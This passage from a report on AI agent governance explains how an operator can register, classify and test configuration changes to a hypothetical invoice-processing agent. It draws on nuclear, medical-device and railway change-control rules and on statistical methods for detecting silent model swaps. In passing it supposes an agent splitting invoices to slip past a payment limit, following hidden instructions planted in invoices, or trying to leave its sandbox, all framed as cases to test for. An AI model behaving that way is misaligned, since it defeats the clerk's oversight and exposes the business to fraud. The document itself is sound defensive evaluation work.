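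Balanced designs are rare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a later, larger version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Even with these data, model, benchmark and scaffold effects can only be partly separated, because the data have large gaps. Running every combination would cost too much, so only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark, and most benchmarks share just one scaffold. When a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, its effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's.

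A small study can test every combination of model and scaffold, but then it has too few runs of each. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in a scaffold with ordinary tool calls and 40% in a ReAct loop, a difference of four tasks. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. A scaffold that adds worked examples to the prompt widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from one task to three.

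That last result would be an interaction of 13 points, but it rests on two tasks. With $n$ independent runs in each of four cells and success rates near $p$, the standard error of an interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $n = 15$ and $p = 0.7$, the margin of error is about 24 points. Using the same tasks in every cell makes the error somewhat smaller, but it is still too large to reliably detect a 13-point effect. Researchers have also found that, in another subject area, τ-bench's worked examples overlap with its test questions, so the scaffold may be supplying some of the answers.

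### Project Vend

In deployment, operators seldom change one part at a time. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chooses stock, sets prices and deals with customers. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, most sharply when it bought metal cubes and sold them below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes many of Claudius's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and business tools that are easier to use.

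For phase two, Anthropic changed nearly all of Claudius's setup. It moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave it customer-tracking software, better web search and a better browser. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and rewrote Claudius's instructions based on lessons from phase one. The shop expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable and largely stopped having weeks with a negative margin.

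Anthropic's explanation of the first phase suggests that much of the improvement came from the tools and instructions. That may be right, but a newer model might also have refused to sell the cubes at a loss even with the old tools. The new shops also brought new customers, and the staff may have tired of talking Claudius into discounts. MarketNews' *Project Vend*, a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that there was no clean line between the phases and that Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, so the dates don't help separate these causes.

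To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, ideally in a simulated shop where the customers behave the same way each time. Separating them matters to someone writing a general rule about which changes need reassessment. It would be a waste of money for a business that only wants a working shop, or for a safety assessor who only needs to know whether the new Claudius is safe, since that depends on the combination of model and tools it runs with.

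### How far the evidence supports a ranking

The table combines the results above with the single-factor studies of models, scaffolds, tools and data sources. "Clean" means the experimenters changed essentially one part and used comparable tasks.

| Change | Largest clean effect | Typical effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +55 points (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3) | About +24 points on SWE-bench for a new generation; −4 to +7 on exam-style questions between neighbouring versions | Good, though mostly from software tasks |
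| Scaffold, including context management | +36 to +81 points, depending on reasoning effort (GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3) | Usually under 5 points between mature coding scaffolds; well over 10 when one suits the model or task badly | Good for coding, thin elsewhere |
| Tools | +42 points (Claude Opus 4.6 with a chemistry simulator) | From almost nothing to +30 on tasks that need the tool; often a loss on tasks that don't | Fair; few studies, and token use sometimes changed too |
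| Data sources | +70 points (GPT-4-Turbo with the relevant filing) | +2 to +15 points from web search | Fair; the largest effect is from 2023, and leaked answers inflate some others |
| Permissions | None in these studies | Probably close to zero on ordinary benchmarks | Poor; this is an argument, not a measurement |

The evidence suggests that, at least in coding, a new generation of model usually adds more capability than a swap between mature scaffolds. The survey's figures support this, as does Liu and Han's experiment, in which changing the model altered about twice as many results as changing the scaffold. Tools and data sources have no fixed rank because their effect depends on whether the task needs them and whether the model can use them.

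The largest effects can't be used to rank the parts. Changes to each of the first four have produced gains of more than 40 points, and the biggest gains from scaffolds, tools and data sources all came from removing an obstacle. Astra had been losing its own reasoning, Opus 4.6 had been doing chemistry without a simulator, and GPT-4-Turbo had been answering questions about documents it couldn't see. The column is also biased towards the parts researchers study most, because the largest result from many experiments tends to be higher than the largest from a few.

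A reassessment rule should give more weight to large effects than to typical ones. If OpenAI had exempted changes to context settings because scaffold edits usually have little effect, it would have exempted the two settings that tripled Sol's score. Whether a change removes something that has been limiting the agent is a better guide than the average effect, and an operator can often tell this from the agent's failed runs.

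### Permissions and dangerous capabilities

None of the crossed studies varies permission. A useful experiment would run the same agent in a simulated company, with and without a clerk approving its actions, and measure the money lost and the number of irreversible actions. It should also vary the model, because it isn't clear whether a better model makes the same permission safer or more dangerous overall.

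The ranking also comes almost entirely from harmless tasks such as games, exams and bug reports. The nearest evidence on dangerous capabilities is AISI's comparison of two checkpoints in simulated network attacks, which varied only the model, and OpenAI's biology tests of ChatGPT agent, in which the model and the tools changed together. Neither shows whether a scaffold change that adds 2 points on SWE-bench would also add little to an attack on a network. It would be unwise to assume so, because long attacks depend heavily on remembering earlier steps, which is where ARC-AGI-3 showed the largest scaffold effects.

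A crossed experiment on such tasks would need many long attempts. With ten attempts in each of four cells, as in AISI's tests, and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is about 32 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require 400 attempts per cell, or 1,600 in all, on a task that would take a person about 20 hours. If the agent fails every attempt in all four cells, the success rates can't rank the changes. Counting the steps an agent completes, as AISI also does, gives more information from each attempt and can show progress while the success rate is still zero.

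## Listing the changes in advance

The wholesaler will have to approve or refuse changes to its invoice agent long before anyone can reliably rank their effects. It can prepare by keeping a register of the changes it expects and how it will respond to each. Someone who writes the register in January has no reason to play down the effects of a payment project that the treasurer proposes in June.

### Building the register

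The register starts from the last assessment. The assessors accepted the risk for certain reasons, and those reasons rest on assumptions. For the invoice agent, suppose there were four:

- A clerk sees every payment before any money leaves.
- The agent can't send data outside the company.
- It checks every invoice against a purchase order.
- It flags nearly all forged and duplicate invoices.

Measure 7.2 of the European Commission chapter calls for a similar list of conditions from model providers. Deployers don't have this duty, but they can use the same method.

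The wholesaler then lists each of the agent's parts, its exact version, and the person or company that controls it. Parts that outsiders control are easy to overlook. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for validating agents in drug development. It includes a separate register of outside models, interfaces, vendors and data sources, with an owner and a fallback for each.

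For each part, the wholesaler lists what someone could add, remove, replace or adjust, and compares each possible change with the four assumptions. A change that can't affect any of them is exempt. A change that might affect one needs a targeted test if a short test could show whether it does. A change needs a full reassessment if it clearly breaks an assumption or if its effects are too broad for a short test.

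| Group | Change | Why the last assessment might fail | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Switch between two dated model versions that the assessors tested | It doesn't, if everything else stays the same | Confirm the version | Administrator |
| Exempt | Reword a label that only clerks see | The model never receives it | None | Administrator |
| Exempt | Move the purchase-order archive to a new server with the same contents and access rights | The agent reads the same records | Confirm that lookups work | Administrator |
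| Targeted test | Edit the standing instructions | The agent may skip a check | Ordinary, forged and duplicate invoices | Head of accounts |
| Targeted test | Install a routine scaffold update | It may drop old messages or weaken the sandbox | The same invoices, long tasks and attempts to leave the sandbox | Head of IT |
| Targeted test | Add an exchange-rate lookup that accepts only a currency and a date | The agent may use the wrong rate, or the limit on inputs may fail | Foreign invoices and attempts to send other text | Head of IT |
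| Full reassessment | Move to a new base model | Skills, defaults and refusals all change | All tests, with old and rewritten prompts | Finance director and an outside reviewer |
| Full reassessment | Add a code interpreter or free web browsing | The agent gains general abilities and possibly a way to send data out | All tests, plus hidden instructions in invoices | Finance director and an outside reviewer |
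| Full reassessment | Let the agent release payments without a clerk | The first assumption is false | Forged invoices in a simulated bank, and a test of whatever replaces the clerk | Finance director and an outside reviewer |
| Full reassessment | Connect the personnel archive | The agent sees new private data and may acquire a new purpose | Data-theft tests and a legal review | Finance director, an outside reviewer and the data protection officer |

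The exempt group is small because even a restriction can cause trouble, so reducing the agent's access isn't enough to exempt a change. If the wholesaler lowers the largest payment the agent may draft, the agent might split a big invoice into two drafts that both look ordinary to the clerk. If the wholesaler limits the agent to this year's ledger, the agent can't spot a duplicate of an invoice from last December.

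*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, recommends a similar division. Every safety-relevant change should get an impact analysis. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. For an invoice agent, the closest equivalent to physical authority is the power to release money.

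The person who wants a change shouldn't be the only one to classify it. Burugupalli and colleagues have quality and governance staff approve the rules for revalidation, while the company using the agent remains accountable for accepting the risk. A small wholesaler has no such staff, but it could ask its outside accountant to review the full reassessments.

### Screening questions from nuclear power

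Operators of US nuclear plants have to sort changes in this way under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59. The text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lets an operator change a plant without prior approval unless the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria compare the plant after the change with its safety analysis report, which describes the accidents the operator has analysed. They adapt fairly easily to the invoice agent:

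| Nuclear criteria | Question for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in how often a known accident or malfunction occurs | Will it make a known mistake, such as paying a duplicate, more often? |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences | Will the same mistake cost more or be harder to catch? |
| An accident of a new type, or a malfunction with a new result | Could something happen that nobody assessed, such as data leaving the company? |
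| A changed limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Does it change a hard limit, such as the clerk's approval? |
| A departure from the approved method of analysis | Will the next test no longer be comparable with the last one? |

If any answer is "yes", the licence must be amended before the change is made. Letting the agent release payments gets a "yes" on both consequences and hard limits. Letting it browse the web freely also gets a "yes", because data could leave the company that way.

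If every answer is "no", the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written record of why. It must also send the regulator a summary of its changes and evaluations at least every 24 months. The wholesaler can record its reasons in two sentences per exempt change. A reviewer can then check whether the exemptions were reasonable, which is impossible if the administrator only remembers the changes that went wrong.

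The question about methods is easy to forget because tests aren't part of an agent's configuration. Suppose the wholesaler starts using a different model to grade its test results, and accuracy rises from 94% to 97%. The improvement may come entirely from a more lenient grader. The register should therefore include changes to the tests, and the wholesaler should regrade some old results after each such change.

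Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, first covers whether the rule applies at all, then screening, then evaluation. The wholesaler can also work in this order, so that it rejects irrelevant cases in a minute and spends its time on the rest.

The parts of the nuclear method that rely on knowing how things fail are harder to apply to AI agents. The wholesaler's list has perhaps a dozen failures that somebody has seen or imagined. An engineer may be able to show that a replacement pump can't cause a new type of accident, but can almost never rule out a new type of failure when the scaffold or model changes.

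Small increases in rare failures are also very hard to measure. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which the agent pays forged invoices, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the wholesaler would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0.998)}{(0.002-0.001)^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

forged invoices for each version. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, a proposed change to the rule would let plants use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. An invoice agent has no risk model of that quality, and a made-up probability would only make a guess look rigorous.

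So the wholesaler needs a third answer, "unknown", and should not treat it as "no". An unknown answer leads to a targeted test, or to a full reassessment if no short test could settle the question. The wholesaler will therefore test more changes than it would under the nuclear rule, which is reasonable because less is known about how the system fails.

### Changes approved before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on using the process for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA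 has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner. The protocol would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained version falls below that rate, the company can't release it under the plan.

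The wholesaler could write a similar plan for routine scaffold updates:

- **Modification:** a new release of the same product, with no new tools, permissions or data sources.
- **Protocol:** run 200 ordinary invoices and 40 forged ones three times each, along with ten long tasks and the sandbox checks. Install the update only if accuracy stays within two points of the assessed version, the agent misses no forgery that it used to catch reliably, and no sandbox check fails. Keep the old version ready for a month.
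- **Impact:** the update could delete messages too early, skip a check or open the sandbox, and the protocol has a test for each.

An update that passes can then go live overnight without a meeting.

A new generation of base model doesn't fit such a plan. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, and they have to keep the device within its intended use. The company with the stroke detector knows what it will add to the training data, but the wholesaler doesn't know what next year's model will be able to do. The wholesaler can choose in advance which tests to run on that model, but it can't yet say whether passing them will be enough.

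The EU's AI Act has a looser version of the same idea. It exempts changes to learning systems that the provider "pre-determined" at the first conformity assessment. The provider must describe these changes in detail in its technical documentation, along with how the system will stay compliant. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also leaves out planned changes, so the provider of an ordinary hiring agent could argue that adding a tool it had planned for is exempt too.

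On that reading, a provider would gain from writing a long, vague list, since "we may add further tools" would cover almost any change. The FDA's approach is better because it ties each specific modification to a test that the new version can fail. European regulators could reach much the same result by interpreting "detailed" strictly.

### Exemption by comparison

The European Commission chapter also lets a provider skip some duties, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. There are three main conditions for each risk:

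- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

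The benchmark condition would miss the wholesaler's new bank credential, because the agent's scores stay the same. The list of differences in the last condition also omits affordances, so the credential would fail the comparison only because it creates a new way to lose money, or under the general wording about other grounds. An operator that adopts this method should compare permissions and data sources explicitly.

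The reference model must have been fully assessed or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. This makes it harder for a provider to approve each version just because it resembles the one before. If the reference later loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests its risks aren't acceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The wholesaler can do the same by recording which fully assessed configuration each exemption relies on, so that it knows which exemptions to reopen if it later finds a fault in that configuration.

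METR's sample framework has a simpler test, which lets a developer omit parts of the assessment for a slightly modified model if the reasons for accepting the original "clearly apply" to it. This is closer to what matters, because an agent's scores can stay the same even when the reason someone accepted its risk no longer holds. But without the Code's more detailed conditions, the test depends heavily on the honesty of whoever applies it. Burugupalli and colleagues add some detail by reusing old evidence only if the configuration, data, tool permissions, workflow boundary and acceptance criteria are sufficiently similar.

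### Six criteria from the railways

EU Regulation 402/2013 asks a railway company that plans a change affecting safety to judge whether the change is "significant". If it is, the company has to go through a formal risk management process, and an independent body assesses the work. If it isn't, the company only has to document its reasons. There are six criteria, which look like this for two changes to the invoice agent:

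| Criterion | Release payments without a clerk | Install a routine scaffold update |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a credible worst case | Repeated payments of up to 10,000 euros to a fraudster | Usually a wrong draft that the clerk can catch |
| Novelty | Common elsewhere, new to the wholesaler | Low |
| Complexity | Low, a single credential | High, with code changes that few people will read |
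| Monitoring | Bank statements show payments, but only after the money has left | Logs show each step, but a changed habit may be hard to spot |
| Reversibility | The bank can cancel the credential in minutes | The old version is still available |
| Accumulation of recent changes | Worse if the agent has also gained web access | Worse after many small updates |

The criteria can conflict. Allowing the agent to release payments is a simple and reversible change, but it is much more dangerous than the harmless-looking update. The regulation gives no formula for weighing the criteria and leaves that to expert judgement. That seems right here, because if the wholesaler just counted the criteria against each change, the update might seem riskier.

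Reversibility also has two meanings. In the railway criterion, it means that the company can go back to the old system. Burugupalli and colleagues use it to mean that someone can undo the agent's output or action. The second meaning matters more for payments, because cancelling the credential doesn't bring back the money.

They do use a formula. A base score from 1 to 10 for the agent's autonomy gets multiplied by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients:

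$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}.$$

They suggest that other fields replace the patient factor with one for their own consequences, such as the integrity of financial records. The invoice agent posts ledger entries by itself, so its base score is 7. Multiplying this by 1.25 for partly reversible actions, 1 for transparency and 1.25 for financial consequences gives 10.9. Letting the agent release payments raises the reversibility factor to 1.5 and the score to 13.1. Both scores are in the "high" category (10 to 20).

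An operator that reassessed only when the category changed would therefore ignore the change that worries the wholesaler most. *VITAL* avoids this by also listing material changes to access permissions as a reason for revalidation. The categories are also fairly arbitrary. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried a narrower range of factors, three of their four worked examples fell into a lower category. A score like this can help an operator decide how thorough an assessment should be, but it is a poor trigger for reassessment.

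Their more useful advice is to base the score on what the agent could do if its controls failed, even if the normal workflow never calls for it. If the bank accepts only drafts from the old credential, the agent can't release payments. If the credential allows payments and only the scaffold blocks them, the assessors should have treated the agent from the start as able to release them.

The railway criterion of accumulation requires a company to consider each new change together with all recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. The nuclear rule is weaker here because, according to eCFR, it treats the safety report as including changes made since its last update, so the baseline moves with each change. If each change could raise a risk by 2% over the previous version, 35 changes could double it without any of them looking large. The wholesaler should compare each new version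 with the last one it fully assessed and keep a list of every change it has exempted since then.

### Ten options and 1,024 configurations

A register has one row per change, but changes also combine. Ten on/off options give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ configurations, more than any operator will test. Testing each option separately isn't enough, because parts that work on their own can fail together when their assumptions or interfaces are incompatible, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes.

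Software testers have a partial answer called pairwise coverage. They choose a few configurations so that, for any two options, at least one test has both on, one has both off, and the other two have one on and the other off. For ten options, called A to J here, six tests are enough:

| Test | Options switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
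| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Listing the changes in advance works well for ordinary software because most of its failures depend on only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that one or two conditions triggered most of the failures they studied, and that none needed more than six. Nobody has shown that agents fail in the same way.

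Pairwise coverage can miss a problem that needs three options. Suppose A lets the invoice agent read e-mail from strangers, F gives it private supplier data, and I lets it browse the web. The six tests in the table include each pair of these options but never all three together, the combination that allows data theft. The tests turn on all three options in 90 of the 120 possible trios and miss the other 30. Twelve well-chosen tests would cover every setting of every three options, but could still miss a problem that needs four.

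Agents also behave partly at random. A fault in ordinary software often appears every time the right conditions are present, so one run per configuration may be enough. But if an agent follows a hidden instruction in only 2% of runs, the wholesaler needs 149 runs per configuration to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Six configurations would then take 894 runs, and all 1,024 would take more than 150,000.

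The wholesaler runs only one configuration at a time, so it has to test only that one and perhaps a few others it expects to use soon. It can also rule out combinations it already knows are dangerous. If it adds a row that forbids A, F and I together without a full reassessment, it can no longer reach 128 of the 1,024 configurations through smaller changes. Pairwise coverage is most useful for approving a range of configurations in advance, for instance so that staff can switch several harmless tools on and off.

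### Agents that change every day

Some coding agents get several releases a week, and an operator may edit prompts every day. If each change triggered a full reassessment, the agent would never be in service, or more likely, staff would stop reporting changes. The three groups are meant to prevent this. Suppose the wholesaler makes 250 changes a year:

| Group | Changes | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
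| Exempt | 200 | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| Targeted test | 45 | 2 hours | 90 hours |
| Full reassessment | 5 | 40 hours | 200 hours |

That comes to 307 hours, compared with 10,000 if every change got a full reassessment. The saving depends mostly on whether the 200 exemptions are justified, so it makes sense to re-examine a sample of them.

The wholesaler can save more time by updating the scaffold only once a month, but this delays security fixes. If a fix is urgent, the wholesaler could install it at once, remove the agent's riskier permissions and restore them after the targeted test.

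The objection still holds for some agents. If an operator gives an agent a new model or a powerful new tool every week, the register will require a full reassessment every week. Without that trigger, the operator would be running an agent whose current version nobody had assessed. Such an agent needs to change less often, or to have permissions so narrow that the operator could accept the risk whatever model or tools it had.

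### Testing once at the upper limit

Model providers have a rival approach that avoids most of this listing. They can test a model once under the strongest conditions they can create, with the best scaffold, every relevant tool and a large computing budget. If the model still can't do something dangerous, it shouldn't be able to do it in a weaker configuration, so later changes within that range need no new capability test. In symbols, if $s(c)$ is the success rate on the dangerous task in configuration $c$, the approach assumes that

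$$s(c) \le s(c_{\max})$$

for every configuration that users might build. One test then replaces 1,024.

Providers are better equipped than deployers to run such a test. The test also covers deployers who never report their changes, which a register can't do. OpenAI uses its best scaffolds and settings, and also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The European Commission chapter requires providers to at least match the skill of likely misusers, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing budget, or by fine-tuning the model. In its sample framework, METR aims for the upper limit of "current and reasonably foreseeable" capabilities.

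Extra tools can distract a model, so the configuration with everything switched on may not be the strongest. Testers should try several strong configurations, including some with short tool lists.

The limit also changes as scaffolds improve. OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on a model's capability, so it watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations as needed. The two context settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 show how far below that capability a result can be.

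Providers can allow for this with the safety margin that the European Commission chapter requires, which METR suggests basing on the accuracy of past evaluations. If earlier tests gave scores up to 25 points too low, as a test of Sol without those settings would have done, a model would have to score below 15% to count as safely under a 40% threshold. Many harmless models would fail with a margin that wide, but a narrower one would sometimes be too small.

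A test at the upper limit also measures only capability, so it gives no information about whether a clerk will stop a forged invoice.

The approach is most useful while a model is considered safe because it can't do the dangerous task. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It has since placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Once a model can do the dangerous task, safety depends on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. A configuration change can remove any of these, so the provider then needs its own register.

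If the wholesaler knows that its provider ran a good upper-limit test, it can justify ignoring catastrophic misuse when it edits a prompt or installs a scaffold update. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a comparison from late 2025, looked at one model from each of eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as custom scaffolds, tools and extra computing. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned". Those five may have run such tests without publishing them, but a customer that doesn't know about a test can't base an exemption on it.

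## Noticing a change and choosing what to re-test

A register helps only if the wholesaler finds out when something changes. Software can check the parts of the agent that the wholesaler controls. For the parts that other companies control, the wholesaler often has to look for signs of change in the agent's behaviour.

### A signed record of the configuration

When the assessors finish, they can save a file that lists the exact model version, the scaffold's code version, every prompt, every tool with its full description, the permissions and the data sources. A program then computes the file's hash, a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash, and constructing a different file with the same hash is impractical. The assessors sign the hash with a cryptographic key that only they hold. Each time someone releases or restarts the agent, the release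 software lists the live configuration in the same format, computes its hash, and starts the agent only if the hash matches the signed one.

The list has to describe the live system. If the treasurer gives the bank credential more permissions on the bank's website, none of the wholesaler's files change, so the software has to retrieve the credential's current permissions from the bank. A credential can also change while the agent is running, so the check should run at regular intervals as well as at each release.

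A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. With a single hash for everything, a reworded label would block the agent just as a new payment permission would. The wholesaler could hash each part separately and assign signing keys according to its register, so that the administrator can sign exempt changes but only the finance director can sign a wider payment permission.

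*Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes five levels of maturity. At the first, teams edit prompts by hand and can't return to an earlier version. By the third, automated tests control each release, and software records who changed what and checks for departures from the approved configuration. At the fourth, the software restores that configuration automatically. AWS sells the products it recommends for these steps, but the order makes sense because software can't detect a departure until someone has approved a configuration to compare against.

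Pinning the model means requesting a dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one. The wholesaler then decides when $M$ changes, at least until the provider retires that version.

### What a matching record can miss

A provider can change the model behind a fixed name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but a customer's configuration file would not have changed.

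Bugs in the provider's infrastructure can also change a model's output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues note that the problem went undetected for weeks.

The provider of a remote tool can change the tool's description or its code after the assessment. The scaffold can detect a changed description by hashing the tool list each time it connects and comparing the hash with that of the assessed list. This check doesn't detect a code change that leaves the description the same. Test calls with known answers help a little with that, for example asking an exchange-rate tool for the rate on a particular day last year.

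New content in a connected source is harder still. A hash of the invoice mailbox would change with every message, making it useless as an alarm. The wholesaler can record who can write to each source and treat a change in that list as an event. The contents themselves need constant protection, such as the clerk's approval.

### Statistical tests for a different model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why re-running a benchmark can fail as a check for a silent model change. A lower score may come from a different temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks its words) instead of a different model. A dishonest provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which keeps the score close to the original. The paper adds that auditors rarely have the budget to repeat benchmarks often.

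Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. They collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference $P$ and from the service under test $Q$. They measured the similarity $k$ of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

$$\overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q),$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If one model wrote everything, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute it.

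With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. It was much less likely to detect one mild form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

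*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) queries a reference model 100 times for each answer from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester has to run that reference locally and read its internal token scores, so the method works only for models with published parameters. For a closed model, the wholesaler can instead use the service's earlier answers as the reference. That shows whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

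Chauvin and colleagues made this kind of monitoring much cheaper. They look for short prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words, even at the lowest temperature. Suppose it answers "A" or "B" equally often. A tiny change to its parameters can break the tie, after which it always answers "A". One prompt isn't enough to detect this, because an unchanged model will also give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, an unchanged model will do this on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

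They monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days with five prompts and three answers to each, and found lasting changes in eight. The Together AI redirect explains one of these changes. The others could be due to new models, quantization or different server hardware. Most of the 53 were inexpensive services on the marketplace OpenRouter, so changes may be less common in dated versions that a large developer serves itself. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. In a separate search of 131 services, they found suitable prompts for about three quarters. The method also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first word.

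Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, studied companies that resell access to other companies' models. The researchers audit a service by asking it five questions 50 times each and comparing the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question. Each question asks for a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which ones they pick most often. The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and detected most substitutions. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was right more than 99.5% of the time.

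The test can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but someone has changed its system prompt or settings. It can't distinguish a different model from an undisclosed tool, though the wholesaler would want to know about either. A more serious weakness is that a dishonest reseller can recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a daily test of an unchanged model will raise about 18 a year. If the wholesaler checks each alarm with a second, independent test, it can expect about one false alarm a year.

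Partial changes are much harder to detect. If only a share $s$ of requests goes to a faulty server, the difference between the samples is proportional to $s$, so the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/s^2$. A test that needs 250 requests to detect a complete replacement would need nearly 10,000 to detect a fault affecting 16% of them. It would also need more reference answers.

None of these tests shows whether a change is dangerous, so after a confirmed alarm the wholesaler should treat the model as new and remove the agent's riskier permissions until the new version has been tested. The tests also cover only the model, so they would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. Anthropic at first found complaints about those faults hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

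### When performance moves and the change log is silent

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches from March to August, using a checklist of problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. In that time the firm made three releases that could affect the agent's behaviour.

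Adjusted for differences between reviewers, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The largest single step, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. When Zhang and Esposito excluded movement across the three releases, their estimate of the score's typical weekly movement rose only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.086 standard deviations.

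The study offers three possible explanations. Someone may have changed a setting that the firm keeps outside its code repository, the provider may have updated the model behind its fixed name, or the mix of interviews may have changed. Software jobs, for example, rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the study doesn't prove there was a silent configuration change. It does show that a firm that re-tested only after recorded releases would have had no reason to re-test in late May. At AWS's highest maturity level, software traces every change in quality to a particular version of the agent, which this firm's log could not have supported.

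Zhang and Esposito also estimate how long a test result stays useful. If $P$ is the variance of the latest estimate, $q$ the variance that unexplained movement adds each week, and $D$ the smallest change the firm cares about, the uncertainty reaches the size of $D$ after

$$\frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks. With $D = 0.20$ (the largest change across any release), $q = 0.086^2$ and $P$ of about 0.003, that is five weeks. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, and the formula assumes gradual movement, whereas this agent's score moved in a few steps. Five weeks is therefore a poor rule for other agents, but the result is a good reason to re-test at intervals even when the record still matches.

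The measurements can change too. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another, and after the stricter reviewer joined in May, the raw average stayed flat even though the agent improved. Adjusting for the difference between reviewers was possible only because one reviewer had scored every batch. On a pre-release version of the agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely changed, so the wholesaler should also ask its testers for their overall impression.

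### Three depths of re-testing

Once the wholesaler knows about a change, it has to decide how deeply to test. The register already assigns each expected change to a group, and in practice there are three kinds of testing.

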